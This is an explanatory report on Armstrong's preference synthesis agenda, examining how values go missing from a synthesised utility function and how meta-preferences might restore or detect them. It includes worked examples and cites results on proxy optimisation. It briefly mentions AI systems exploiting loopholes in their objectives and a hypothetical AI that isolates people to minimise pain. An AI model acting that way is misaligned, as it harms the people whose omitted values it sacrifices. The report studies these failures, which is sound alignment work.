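# Meta-preferences as a safeguard against omitted values in preference synthesis

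## What preference synthesis is and how a value can be left out

Preference synthesis is a proposal for giving an artificial intelligence its goals. It combines one person's many partial, conflicting preferences into a single utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. An AI could then choose the actions that lead to the highest number. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked out most of the proposal in 2018 and 2019 and wrote it up as a research agenda. The agenda covers one person at a time, and Armstrong left aside how to weigh one person's function against another's.

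The weak point of preference synthesis is that it can leave values out. An AI that maximises a utility function has no reason to protect anything the function omits, and people are bad at listing what they care about. But they do have views about their own values, such as that they ought to be kinder, or that a snap judgement should not outweigh a settled conviction. These views are called meta-preferences, and Armstrong gives them a large part in the synthesis. They may also work as a safeguard by exposing values that the synthesis has missed.

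### Why anyone would want a utility function

Human preferences do not look much like a utility function, and Armstrong does not claim that they do. He wants one for the sake of stability, as he explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Suppose a diner would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for the mousse again. The diner soon notices the circle and stops, but the dessert they stop at depends on the order in which the waiter made the offers. Preferences that do not fit a utility function drift in the same way on a larger scale, under pressures that nobody chose.

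Armstrong also expects people who learn to edit their own minds to make themselves more consistent, because inconsistency makes them lose things they want. He points to investment bankers who have trained themselves to come close to maximising expected money. If people will end up with some utility function anyway, he would rather construct an adequate one at the start than accept whichever one drift produces.

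*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects this kind of approach. It argues that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that two values have no common measure. Armstrong answers such objections by arguing that a utility function can represent almost any pattern of choice, even one that depends on the order of events. For instance, a strict rule-follower's function equals one if they have obeyed every rule and zero otherwise. This is right, but it only shows that a suitable function exists. Armstrong concedes in the same interview that constructing it may lose things in practice.

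### From small comparisons to one function

Preference synthesis cannot rely on behaviour alone. Armstrong had earlier co-written a proof that an observer cannot work out both what an agent wants and how rational it is just by watching it act. For example, a chess player who loses may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong therefore places preferences inside people's mental models, the small internal pictures they use to compare situations. He acknowledges that this is a choice of definition rather than a discovery.

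A partial preference is a comparison within such a model, along one dimension, with everything else fixed. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema would rather go with a friend than alone. The model contains the film, the person and the friend's presence or absence, and almost everything else could change without affecting the judgement. The post *simple and composite partial preferences* gives even simpler examples, such as "I don't like getting punched" and "that was embarrassing".

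A person has hardly any of these comparisons in mind at a given moment, so Armstrong draws them out with one-step hypotheticals. These are short questions about imagined situations that bring out a preference without leading the person through a long argument. For example, the question can ask someone to imagine living in space with their family, but it shouldn't come with an hour of argument about the merits of space. Questions can create preferences as well as reveal them, and a skilled questioner with enough time can talk people into almost anything. Even a short question sometimes sets off a chain of reasoning, in which case the answer is a composite of several simple comparisons. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what one would owe to conscious plants, because everyday concepts stop applying clearly there.

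The tool has a known weakness, which *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* illustrates with an example. A person wants apples today and wrongly believes they will want apples tomorrow, when they would actually want oranges. If asked today what they will want tomorrow, they will sincerely give the wrong answer. The post takes this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over a period rather than at a single moment.

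Each partial preference has a weight, a number for how strongly the person holds it relative to their other preferences. Armstrong considers extraction the more important half of the project, and mostly empirical work. He suggests, for example, that people might write down their thoughts while researchers track changes in their brains.

The method next combines the preference about one film and one friend with others about films and company to form a broader judgement about what the person likes to watch and with whom. It then extends that judgement to unfamiliar cases, such as whether virtual reality that gave a convincing sense of another person's presence would count as being with a friend. Similarly, it might generalise a fear of being mugged into an aversion to violence and theft in every possible world. The resulting judgement ranks all worlds, but only by that one narrow criterion.

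This step is hard to apply to some preferences. To extend a preference for happy conscious experience to every possible world, the method would have to determine which physical systems are conscious, and no clustering algorithm does that. Armstrong agreed in 2019 that standard machine learning could not do this, and he placed the difficulty at an earlier stage, where the method connects symbols in the brain to things in the world.

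The generalised preferences need a common scale before anyone can add them up. In the interview Armstrong uses one on which a preference's best possible outcome scores one and its average outcome scores zero, though he says he has found no scaling with all the formal properties he would like. The basic synthesis is then a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here x is a possible world, each u is a generalised and rescaled preference, and each w is its weight. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, because few preferences are exact opposites. For example, a person with both charitable and violent urges might end up doing charity work and playing aggressive online games. Armstrong thinks preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so for these he replaces the sum with a smoothed minimum. This formula stays close to the least satisfied preference,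 so that none of them falls too far.

These rules make up the default method, the way of combining preferences that the designers fix at the start and that meta-preferences may then modify. The method must always return an answer, even where the data run out. *Full toy model for preference learning* runs the procedure on an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot counts it as bad when an object moves along the belt, but it has no preference that compares a blue egg on the belt with a blue egg elsewhere. With nothing to connect the two categories, the procedure sets their averages equal, which gives some positions on the belt a positive value that common sense rules out. A gap in the data can therefore appear in the finished function as an ordinary number rather than a blank.

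### Where meta-preferences come in

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how somebody should combine, extrapolate or correct them. A smoker who wishes they did not want cigarettes has one. So does a person who wants to be more generous or more consistent. Those last two examples appear in *conditional meta preferences*, a short post which mainly argues that many meta-preferences are conditional. For example, people would accept a philosophical position if someone gave them a very convincing argument for it, and they would stop believing in a cause if acting on it led to disaster or if most of their social group turned against it.

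The agenda sorts preferences into six types:

- preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow;
- preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true;
- meta-preferences about one's other preferences, such as wanting to be more generous;
- synthesis meta-preferences, which concern the method of combination, such as wanting simple principles to count for more;
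- meta-preferences that undermine themselves, such as wanting all simple meta-preferences to count for less, which is itself a simple meta-preference;
- global meta-preferences, which are requirements on the synthesis or its outcome as a whole.

Armstrong has no settled treatment for self-undermining meta-preferences. Global meta-preferences stay outside the sum, and the designers use them to shape the method or judge its result. The synthesis can follow "give simple preferences extra weight" as it runs, whereas "the finished function should be simple" is a standard for the function as a whole. All the remaining types enter the calculation. An ordinary meta-preference does so through endorsement, a number for how far one value supports or opposes another, which raises or lowers the other value's weight.

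Armstrong aims for an adequate synthesis rather than an ideal one. A synthesis is adequate if it does not lead to disaster by the person's current values and if every strong value has some influence unless others strongly oppose it. He expects adequacy to depend little on the exact weights. He told the Future of Life Institute that if an even mixture of two moral theories would turn out tolerably, a mixture of 45 to 55 should too, even if the two futures look very different. But he added that no such mixture would be acceptable on its own, since it leaves out so many of our other preferences. His argument covers weights that are somewhat off, but it does not protect a value that never became one of the u's and so, in effect, has a weight of zero.

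### Four kinds of omitted value

An omitted value is something the person cares about, or would come to care about, that has no effect on the synthesised utility function. Values can drop out at different stages, and the remedy depends on the stage. The four names below are this report's working classification, not Armstrong's.

An unasked value is one that a person holds but nobody has elicited. In its ideal form, the agenda uses the answers a person would give to millions of hypothetical questions. Any real version will rely on far fewer, so someone may care a great deal about growing old within walking distance of their sister and never be asked the question that would reveal it.

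An unlisted value is missing from the candidate list, the set of value statements that the synthesis considers. The person may well have mentioned it. If the designers listed only health, income, companionship and leisure, a remark about keeping a grandfather's grave tended matches nothing on the list. Asking the person more questions will not help unless somebody also extends the list.

A suppressed value is on the list of preferences, but the calculation removes it. The sorting robot, for example, has low-weight preferences about the conveyor belt, and these are eliminated by its meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The same arithmetic would remove a person's faint but real attachment, though in the robot's case the deletion looks like reasonable cleanup because the belt values were odd to begin with.

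An unformed value is one the person has not developed yet. Armstrong's example in the interview is a country where someone dubious wins an election and starts behaving in authoritarian ways. Citizens have views about resisting tyranny and about tolerating lawful governments, but many have no preference about this mixture until they face it, and the preference they then form may depend on which facts they learn first. *models of preferences in distant situations* distinguishes the judgement a person would make in such a situation from their present opinion of what that judgement would be, which is all that asking them today can reveal.

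The boundaries are not sharp. A value that nobody asked about will often be missing from the list as well.

### Why one missing value can matter so much

Most people have a very incomplete account of their goals, but this does them little harm because nobody pursues that account to its limit, as a strong optimiser would. For example, a person's wellbeing might be ln(comfort) + ln(friendship), where ln is the natural logarithm, with 10 units of resources to split between the two. The logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so the first units of each good matter most. An even split gives a wellbeing of ln 5 + ln 5, or about 3.22.

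Now the decision goes to a system whose objective contains only comfort. With 9 units on comfort and 1 on friendship, the person's total is 2.20. With 9.9 and 0.1 it is about −0.01, and with 9.99 and 0.01 it is about −2.30. That last move still improves the system's objective, because it adds slightly less than 0.01 to the comfort term, and the 2.30 it takes off the friendship term isn't counted.

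Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the human values all of them. The robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute means decreasing another. The robot keeps increasing proxy utility for as long as it can, and the human never revises the proxy.

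If the world settles into a final state under this process, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still trade a little of it for an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may still be optimal. If the comfort example used a plain sum instead of the two logarithms, every division of the 10 units would be worth 10. The system would still reduce friendship to zero, but the person would be no worse off.

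Their main theorem gives a condition under which this loss is guaranteed. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this excludes worlds in which ever more of one good can make up for ever less of another, as it does in the plain sum. Under this condition, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will push the human's utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. They also prove that the guarantee fails without this condition.

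Their example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the wellbeing of the community. Overall utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only the two attributes that are easiest to measure, revenue and engagement quality, in the proxy. As the recommender optimizes the proxy, overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair. If no attribute can go below zero, maximizing the proxy puts about 7.07 on each of its two attributes and nothing on the others, for a total of about 14.1. An even allocation puts 5 on each of the four, for a total of 20.

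The model is pessimistic because its attributes always compete for resources. In life, satisfying a listed value sometimes also satisfies an omitted one, as satisfying a wish for company may also bring friendship. The model also assumes that the human never intervenes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating the proxy can improve the outcome.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine how capability contributes to the danger. They observe that most known cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives have been benign, and that earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, left unclear whether catastrophic scenarios are easy to avoid. Their model has an agent that knows its environment very well and a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They set the threshold for catastrophe between two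 baselines. One is an untrained robot, which falls over and is useless but harmless. The other is a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary objective, which may rearrange the world beyond recognition.

Under their conditions, keeping a sufficiently capable agent above the threshold would require a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's true preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something of value. A fixed synthesised utility function looks like the kind of objective they describe. But their theorem is about the total amount of information in the objective, and it does not show that losing a single value makes a rich and mostly accurate function catastrophic. The case for worrying about single values still rests on trade-offs like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

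In 2019, Armstrong asked of his own proposal, "Did I think of everything?" He answered that there was certainly a risk of ending up somewhere terrible by omission. He thought the very worst outcomes were unlikely, partly because people so strongly want to avoid them, but he did not think this settled the matter. His greatest fear was that the method would become a series of patches, each correcting one known failure, added until he could think of no more. Running out of patches is poor evidence of safety, because the failures that remain are the ones nobody could foresee. Armstrong wrote that he was not yet sure what to do about this.

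Someone who cannot name a value missing from the list of their preferences may still think the list is too short to cover everything that matters to them, or object to anyone optimizing hard based on it. These opinions are meta-preferences, which the synthesis is already designed to include. This raises the question of whether they can make up for the missing value.

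## How meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences

Armstrong first answered this question in detail in 2018, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. *Resolving human values* refers to values and meta-values, and to a reward function instead of the utility function in his later writing, but the ideas carry over. His method first combines ordinary values, then lets values raise or lower each other's weights, and finally lets some values change the method itself. Armstrong presents it as a first attempt with some arbitrary choices, so the exact numbers it produces don't deserve much trust. We can be more confident about which values the method can reach at all, and this determines whether a meta-preference can restore an omitted value.

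### Weights and endorsements

The method begins with the candidate list, which Armstrong defines as all the statements about values that the person might agree to, more or less strongly. His running example is someone who agrees with both "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". The method also uses a set of rewards, which are scores for the things that the statements favour. The bacon reward is 1 if the person always indulges and 0 if they never do, and the slimness reward is the reverse. For simplicity, Armstrong builds every reward from a finite number of basic ones.

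An AI then estimates how far the person accepts each statement, as a weight from 0 to 100. It doesn't have to rely on what the person says about this. If someone sometimes eats bacon, feels sad about gaining weight and takes precautions against temptation, both statements clearly have some weight.

The AI also estimates endorsements, which run from −1 for full disapproval to 1 for full approval. A statement can endorse a reward, as "I like eating bacon" endorses the bacon reward. It can also endorse or oppose another statement, which makes it a meta-preference. "Short-term values are less important", for example, gives "I like eating bacon" an endorsement of −1. Armstrong sets every statement's endorsement of itself to zero, so no value can raise its own weight directly.

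The support for a reward R is the sum of weight times endorsement over all the statements on the list:

support(R) = w(v₁)·θ(v₁, R) + w(v₂)·θ(v₂, R) + …

Here each v is a statement, w is its weight and θ (theta) is its endorsement of the reward. The AI multiplies each reward by its support, adds up the results and maximises the total. If liking bacon has weight 40 and wanting to be slim has weight 30, and each fully endorses its own reward, the AI maximises 40 × bacon + 30 × slimness.

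This formula gives the wrong result for a third statement, "I'm not worried about my weight". Suppose it has weight 50 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness. The support for slimness becomes 30 − 50 = −20, and an AI that maximises −20 × slimness will try to make the person fat, which they never wanted. Someone who doesn't want to care about their weight disapproves of both slimness and its opposite, while someone who wants to be fat approves of the opposite. Armstrong's fix is to let disapproval reduce the support for a reward to zero but no further, so slimness drops out of the function. This protection is limited because a strong optimiser can still use up whatever the function leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

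A weight of zero can mean that the person has no opinion on the statement, or that they thought about it carefully and found it irrelevant or bad. Armstrong mentions both possibilities, but the method stores the same number for each. A meta-preference that raises the weight of a forgotten value above zero will therefore do the same for a rejected one, unless some other statement records the rejection as disapproval.

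Armstrong has a partial remedy for missing opinions that doesn't rely on meta-preferences. In his example, a person who has never thought about liposuction gives no weight to "I want to avoid liposuction" now, though they might have firm views after some reflection. The AI forecasts the weight they would give the statement in futures where they form an opinion without the AI manipulating them into it, then averages those weights, counting later days for less. With Armstrong's suggested discount of 999/1000 per day, a day a thousand days from now counts about 37% as much as today.

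Armstrong says that defining the right set of futures is vital and that he hasn't yet done it. The forecast can also depend on how someone first describes the procedure to the person. Where forecasting works, it could give weight to a value the person hasn't been asked about or hasn't yet formed. It can also move weight between values. Many people want to be slim because they expect it to bring health or status. If they would find slimness empty without those, the AI gives slimness a low weight and health or status a high one. But the AI makes a separate forecast for each statement on the list, so a value that isn't on the list gets no forecast and can't gain weight this way.

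### The ordering rule

When two values endorse each other, such as a wish to be generous and a wish to be kind, each one's weight depends on the other's, so neither can be settled first. Armstrong knew of elaborate methods for handling this circularity, including Scott Aaronson's eigenmorality, which rates people by how well they cooperate with others who have high ratings. He chose a simpler method and told readers who dislike mathematics to skip it, since it held "no real insight".

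His rule puts all the statements on the list in some order and works through them one at a time. The first statement keeps its own weight. Every later statement gets its own weight plus whatever the earlier ones contribute through their endorsements, and if the result is negative the rule replaces it with zero:

adjusted(v) = max(0, W(v) + the sum of adjusted(u)·θ(u, v) over every u that comes before v)

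W(v) is the statement's own weight, including any forecast. An earlier statement contributes according to its adjusted weight, so some of the support it has gained carries over to later statements. The result depends on the order of the statements, and there is no reason to prefer any one order, so Armstrong averages the results over every possible order. The averaged weights then replace the original ones in the formula for rewards.

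A list of only 20 statements can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. A real program would have to sample some of these orders at random, which is a reasonable way to estimate an average.

### Three worked cases

Suppose that a person cares a great deal about their friends, but nobody has asked about this and the forecast missed it, so friendship is on the list with a weight of 0. The person also holds "I want to keep the ties that make me who I am", which has a weight of 0.5 and endorses friendship at 0.6. (The size of the scale doesn't matter here.) If the statement about ties comes before friendship, friendship gets 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If friendship comes first, it stays at 0, because no earlier statement endorses it. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so averaging over them gives friendship a final weight of 0.15. Other statements on the list don't change this result as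 long as they neither endorse nor oppose these two.

Several meta-preferences can add their support together. Four statements like the one about ties, with the same weight and endorsement, would bring friendship to 0.6, which is more than the weight of any one of them. Indirect support counts for much less. Suppose the statement about ties also had a weight of 0 and drew all its support from a more general one, "I want to stay the person I am", which has a weight of 0.5, with both endorsements at full strength. Friendship would then get 0.5 only if the general statement came first, the ties second and friendship last. This happens in one order in six, so friendship would average about 0.08. With one more step in the chain, it would happen in one order in 24. The rule therefore favours meta-preferences that bear directly on the forgotten value over more general ones that reach it through several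 others.

The weak point in this rescue is the endorsement of 0.6. If nobody has asked the person about friendship, the AI still has to work out that friendships are among the ties the person means. It might infer this from the ordinary meaning of the words, or from the person's answer to a question about ties in general. But if it treats every endorsement it hasn't measured as zero, friendship's weight also stays at zero. A thousand statements have 999,000 possible endorsements between them, so most would have to be inferred.

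If friendship is left off the list, the person still holds the statement about ties just as strongly and, if asked, would immediately say they mean their friends. But the method stores endorsements only for statements and rewards it already contains, so the 0.5 has nothing to multiply. The statement about ties could still endorse a reward for friendship directly if the designers included one among the basic rewards, but designers who forgot friendship when writing the statements may well have forgotten it there too.

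In theory, Armstrong's list contains everything the person might agree to, but some preferences will be missing once someone has to write it down. The person could even agree with the statement "this list leaves out things I care about", and the designers could add it to the list with a very high weight. This wouldn't change the finished function, because the statement doesn't endorse any preference on the list.

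In the last case, two values each have a weight of 0.5 and fully endorse each other. A naive procedure would raise one to 1, use that to raise the other to 1.5, and continue forever. Armstrong's rule counts each endorsement at most once per ordering of the values. The first value in an ordering keeps its weight of 0.5 and the second gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so each value averages 0.75 over the two orderings.

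The weights can't grow forever, but they can still grow a lot in larger groups of values that endorse each other. If ten values with a weight of 0.5 all fully endorse each other, each value in an order gets twice the adjusted weight of the one before it, and the average is about 51. A value that starts at 0.5 and has no endorsements stays at 0.5. Weak endorsements cause only mild growth, and at 0.1 each, the ten values end at about 0.8. But if a person's principles all strongly support each other, they could far outweigh an isolated attachment, such as the wish to keep a grandfather's grave tended. In a footnote to his 2019 agenda, Armstrong says he would let meta-preferences decide more about their own synthesis if he had a method that always reached an answer and did not artificially boost some preferences through feedback. Averaging over orders always reaches an answer, but it does not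 prevent the boost.

So the algorithm can restore an unasked value if the value is on the list and something else on the list endorses it. The figure of 0.15 depends on Armstrong's decision to average over orders, and a different rule would produce a different figure. But any rule that only recalculates the weights of listed values gives unlisted values no weight.

### What a small weight is worth

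Whether a weight of 0.15 is enough depends on how the person's wellbeing responds to each good. In the earlier example, the person's wellbeing is ln(comfort) + ln(friendship), and there are 10 units of resources to divide. If the AI maximises 0.5 × ln(comfort) + 0.15 × ln(friendship), the best division is about 7.7 units for comfort and 2.3 for friendship. The person's wellbeing is then about 2.88, compared with 3.22 for an even split. Although this weight on friendship is less than a third of what it should be, it prevents nearly all of the harm of leaving friendship out.

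This result depends largely on the logarithms. With the plain sum 0.5 × comfort + 0.15 × friendship, each unit adds more value when allocated to comfort, so the optimiser allocates nothing to friendship, just as it would if friendship's weight were zero.

Armstrong generally keeps even very weak preferences. He explains why in *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019), which applies a simplified version of the 2018 method to population ethics, the question of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. He argues that a weak preference makes little practical difference to most decisions, so keeping one that doesn't belong loses a little efficiency, but simplifying too far could lose most of what people value. Most of the AI catastrophes people have described involve utility functions that are too simple.

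His imagined person has not thought hard about population ethics. They lean vaguely towards total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. They also like equality, and they remember many examples of good and bad societies from history and fiction. Their one relevant meta-preference is for simple theories. The AI predicts how they would react to the mere addition argument. Roughly, the argument is that adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a world worse, and neither does then sharing the wellbeing more equally. Repeated often enough, these steps lead to the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The AI predicts that the person would accept the steps but be repelled by the conclusion.

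Armstrong gives total utilitarianism only some extra weight for its simplicity, in proportion to how strongly the person already favours total wellbeing over equality, although a preference for simplicity could have led him to adopt it alone. The finished function has three terms: total wellbeing, equality, and a term fitted to the remembered examples, which mostly gives priority to people who are worse off. Their weights are similar enough that the function favours worlds that do well on all three. It mainly rules out worlds that maximise one by severely sacrificing the others.

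Armstrong also admits that the extra weight depends on how he set up the test. He tested the mere addition argument against total utilitarianism and egalitarianism separately. If he had tested it against a mixture of the two, the argument would have failed and simplicity would have added no weight. He tested them separately because the argument sounds persuasive even to people whose other views should lead them to reject it. The same meta-preference with the same weight can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on whether designers apply it before or after combining the other preferences.

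A commenter on the post objected to plain sums. If each term grows linearly with the resources spent on it, the AI puts almost everything into one term. A slight preference for not wiping out all beetles would then result in a few beetles in a little box. The commenter also imagined a thousand weak preferences with strict limits on their size, one of which is defined incorrectly and reaches a value of a million in a world full of paperclips. On this view, every restored value adds a small risk, because someone has to define it correctly. Armstrong agreed, and said that a smoothed minimum was probably better than a sum. He still thought that throwing preferences away was a bad idea, and said that keeping them was necessary but not sufficient.

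The effect of a weight also depends on the common scale for the rewards. In this post Armstrong defines one unit for each preference as the difference between the best and the worst that the person could do for it. Another commenter objected that this makes the result depend on how capable the person is, so two people with the same outlook would get different functions if one could achieve more than the other. Armstrong replied that the scale is meant to measure how much difference it makes to each preference whether the person works for or against it, so the full effect of their abilities counts. For the forgotten friendship, 0.15 could therefore be a strong influence or a faint one even if every weight and endorsement is right.

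In *Toy model piece 5*, Armstrong later showed that adding up scaled preferences can give two options the same score even though the person directly prefers one of them. Suppose, for example, that someone prefers an evening with friends to an evening of reading, and prefers reading to both television and housework. Each comparison adds half a point to the preferred option and subtracts half a point from the other. The evening with friends scores 0.5. Reading loses half a point once and gains it twice, so it also scores 0.5. They tie because the questioner never compared friends with television or housework. Under plain addition, then, a value can score too low because it came up in too few questions, even if it is on the list and has its proper weight.

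One repair is to ask the missing questions. Another is to choose scores whose differences match the stated strengths of the comparisons as closely as possible. Armstrong does roughly this with the sorting robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*.

### Levels instead of orders

By 2019 Armstrong had replaced the average over all orders with a single order. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarizes the new procedure as sorting the partial preferences by how "meta" they are, aggregating them from the top level down, and updating the procedure after each level. A meta-preference may refer only to preferences below its own level. The combined meta-preferences at each level raise or lower the weights on the levels below, until the method reaches ordinary preferences about the world.

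For example, the sorting robot's preference for putting a red cube in the right bin rather than the wrong one has a weight of 20, and the matching preference for blue eggs has a weight of 17. The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This moves each of the other two weights by 1 towards the other, to 19 and 18. A meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would have made them equal.

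Under this version, the forgotten friendship ends with a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.15, because the statement about ties is always a level above friendship and so always applies first. In the comfort example, this raises the person's wellbeing from 2.88 to about 3.15. If friendship is missing from the list, nothing changes, because there is still no entry for the statement about ties to raise. Two values that endorse each other don't fit this version, since each would have to be above the other. Armstrong sets such circles aside as a separate problem.

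A higher-level preference doesn't always override a lower-level one. Armstrong gives the example of a person who has a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour and a strong love for a particular person. If the wish has a weight of 0.1 and fully disapproves of the love, which has a weight of 0.9, the love still keeps a weight of 0.8. *Learning (meta-)preferences* describes a stricter scheme, in which higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones, so the vague wish would override the love. The post acknowledges that some balance would be better, because a wish to stop procrastinating is good only as long as it doesn't stifle the imagination too much, but it gives no rule for finding that balance. Someone who wants to protect deep attachments that a person has never turned into principles should prefer the weighted 2019 version.

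The 2018 rule is safer in one respect, though. A value that already has some weight loses nothing in the orders where it comes before all its opponents. With one opponent it keeps at least half of its weight, and with two at least a third. The only way to remove it completely is to disapprove of the reward behind it, as in the slimness example. The version by levels doesn't guarantee that a value keeps any weight. The robot's preferences about the conveyor belt have weights of 2 and 1, and a meta-preference with a weight of 2 reduces both to zero. Under the 2018 rule they would have kept weights of 1 and 0.5.

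### Changing the method itself

Someone might accept all the weights and still object to the way the method combines them. The 2018 post adds a final stage for such people. Armstrong considers all possible methods of combination and lets statements endorse or oppose them, just as they endorse or oppose rewards. Each method produces its own reward function, and the final function is the sum of these, each multiplied by the support for its method.

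Suppose that the default method gives friendship a weight of 0.15, and an alternative, which always applies meta-preferences first, gives it 0.3. The person has a synthesis meta-preference for the alternative. If that preference and the default method have equal weight, friendship gets 0.225. If the default has nine times the preference's weight, friendship gets 0.165. The weight of the default therefore limits how much people can influence the method. Armstrong notes in *Full toy model for preference learning* that ordinary meta-preferences depend only on their weights relative to other preferences, while synthesis meta-preferences also depend on the weight of the default.

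The robot's own synthesis meta-preference is to give less weight to preferences whose strength varies when someone rephrases the question. This is sensible because varying answers are less reliable, but it could count against a value that a person is only beginning to form, since their answers about it will probably vary more than most. Rationality can enter the synthesis in the same way. *Toy model #6* explains that the 2019 agenda treats it as a synthesis meta-preference, one of several ways to resolve contradictions. The post suggests making rationality an explicit part of the process and defining it with one-step hypotheticals.

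In Armstrong's 2018 method, there was one part that meta-preferences could not change. He measures the support for each method using weights that the default method has already produced. Even if someone's strongest wish is to stop averaging over orders, the procedure still averages over orders to decide how much that wish counts. Armstrong noticed this gap and left it open. He doubted that many people have strong views about such things, and he guessed that anyone who did would mostly be trying to benefit some particular value. If he is right, an odd demand about the method may be a sign that a value has been omitted, and it would be worth asking the person what they are trying to protect.

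The 2019 agenda moves this boundary upwards. The default method combines the highest-level synthesis meta-preferences, the result determines how to combine those one level below, and so on down. The default still governs the top level, even if the meta-preferences at that level are against using it, because the procedure has to start somewhere.

Changing the method could, in principle, account for a value missing from the candidate list, which changing the weights cannot do. All the methods that Armstrong considers work from the same list, but they also take in a description of the person's environment, which he defines to include the person's past. A method could therefore search that past for signs of friendship and reward it even though no statement on the list mentions it, provided that friendship is among the possible rewards. Somebody would first have to design such a method, and the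 person's values would have to support it. The method would also have to recognise a missing value from the evidence of someone's life, and Armstrong's formulas for weights and endorsements do not specify how to do that.

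## Using meta-preferences to find a missing value

The complaint "this list leaves out things I care about" cannot change Armstrong's weighted sum. Anyone checking the synthesis would still want to hear it, even though it gives no hint about which values are missing.

Armstrong's agenda and the discussions around it contain several ways to use people's views about their own values to notice that a value is missing, though he does not treat this search as a separate stage. Some of these methods identify the missing value, while others show only that something has gone wrong.

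They are easier to compare using one of the agenda's examples, in which an AI ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. To turn this into a case of omission, suppose the candidate list contains comfort, health, leisure and avoiding pain, but nothing about being with other people. When asked about pain, the person mentions a quarrel with their brother and a party they weren't invited to. The synthesis generalises these answers into an aversion to being hurt by people. The surest way to satisfy that aversion is to isolate the person while keeping them comfortable and healthy.

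### Values that meta-preferences mention

The simplest check is to compare what the meta-preferences refer to with the list of values. In the example, the person might say "I want to be more forgiving with my friends". The list has no entry for forgiveness or friends, so a program that looked for such mismatches would flag both as possible omissions, and somebody could ask the person about them.

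The agenda already uses meta-preferences in a related way. A learning algorithm needs labels to group similar preferences, and Armstrong suggests taking some of these labels from meta-preferences. Someone who wants to be free of bias must have some idea of what bias is, and the algorithm could use that idea to sort their other preferences. The same idea could also supply an entry missing from the list.

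*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* warns that people often say things about this kind of reasoning that would be disastrous to implement. This is a serious objection to letting meta-preferences control the synthesis, but it matters less when they are used to find a missing value, because a program can learn from a meta-preference without obeying it. A person who says "I wish I cared less about what my neighbours think" reveals that they do care, though whether that value deserves any weight is a separate question.

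The flagged word may still be the wrong thing to record. In another of the agenda's examples, a person wants to date someone because they expect it to bring them happiness and respect, so the synthesis should record those two goals. Armstrong also discusses people who prefer "natural" products. They often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas carry over to unfamiliar worlds better than "natural" does. Replacing the word with these ideas makes it usable, but loses anything else the person meant by it.

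False matches are harder to notice. If the list includes "give money to charity", a program may treat generosity as covered even though the person was thinking of patience with their children. Many values also never come up in a meta-preference. People probably form wishes about themselves mostly where they fall short of their own standards, so someone with an easy, happy social life may have no wish to get better at socializing. The check should therefore work best for missing values that the person struggles with, and worst for those they take for granted.

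### Testing the finished function

Even if nobody mentions a value, its absence can be noticeable in the result. Designers can look for missing values by checking whether the worlds that the finished function ranks highest satisfy global meta-preferences.

For the person in the example, one requirement might be that the best future should not lack anything that fills much of their life now, unless they have said they want to be rid of it. (This test is an illustration and does not come from Armstrong.) The function fails this test because the person now spends perhaps 20 hours a week with other people but would spend none in the world the function ranks highest. Comparing the two lives also reveals that company is missing, even though the test doesn't mention it. But if the person were already isolated and longed for company, nothing would disappear and the function would pass. The test would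 also raise false alarms about things like commuting until the person said they wanted to be rid of them.

Armstrong's definition of an adequate synthesis provides two more tests. The first is that every strong value has some influence unless others strongly oppose it. A program can check this by comparing the weights before and after applying the meta-preferences and looking for strong values whose weights fall to zero. This would find suppressed values, but not the missing value of company, which never had a weight. The second test is that the result is not a disaster by the person's current values, which covers far more and is much harder to check.

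It also leads to a puzzle, which Armstrong himself raises. The function is by definition a synthesis of the person's own preferences, so by what other standard could it be a failure? And if the person has such a standard, why isn't it already in the synthesis? A commenter on the agenda argued that once designers have fixed a procedure for learning values and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check itself against. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he speaks of synthesising the function rather than learning it.

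Armstrong's answer to the puzzle is that some preferences do not fit the format of partial preferences. For example, someone may fear a world that looks attractive but is terrible underneath. Designers could force this fear into that format, perhaps as a preference about what an AI acting as devil's advocate could tell us, but Armstrong thinks that would miss the point, especially for ideas we only partly understand.

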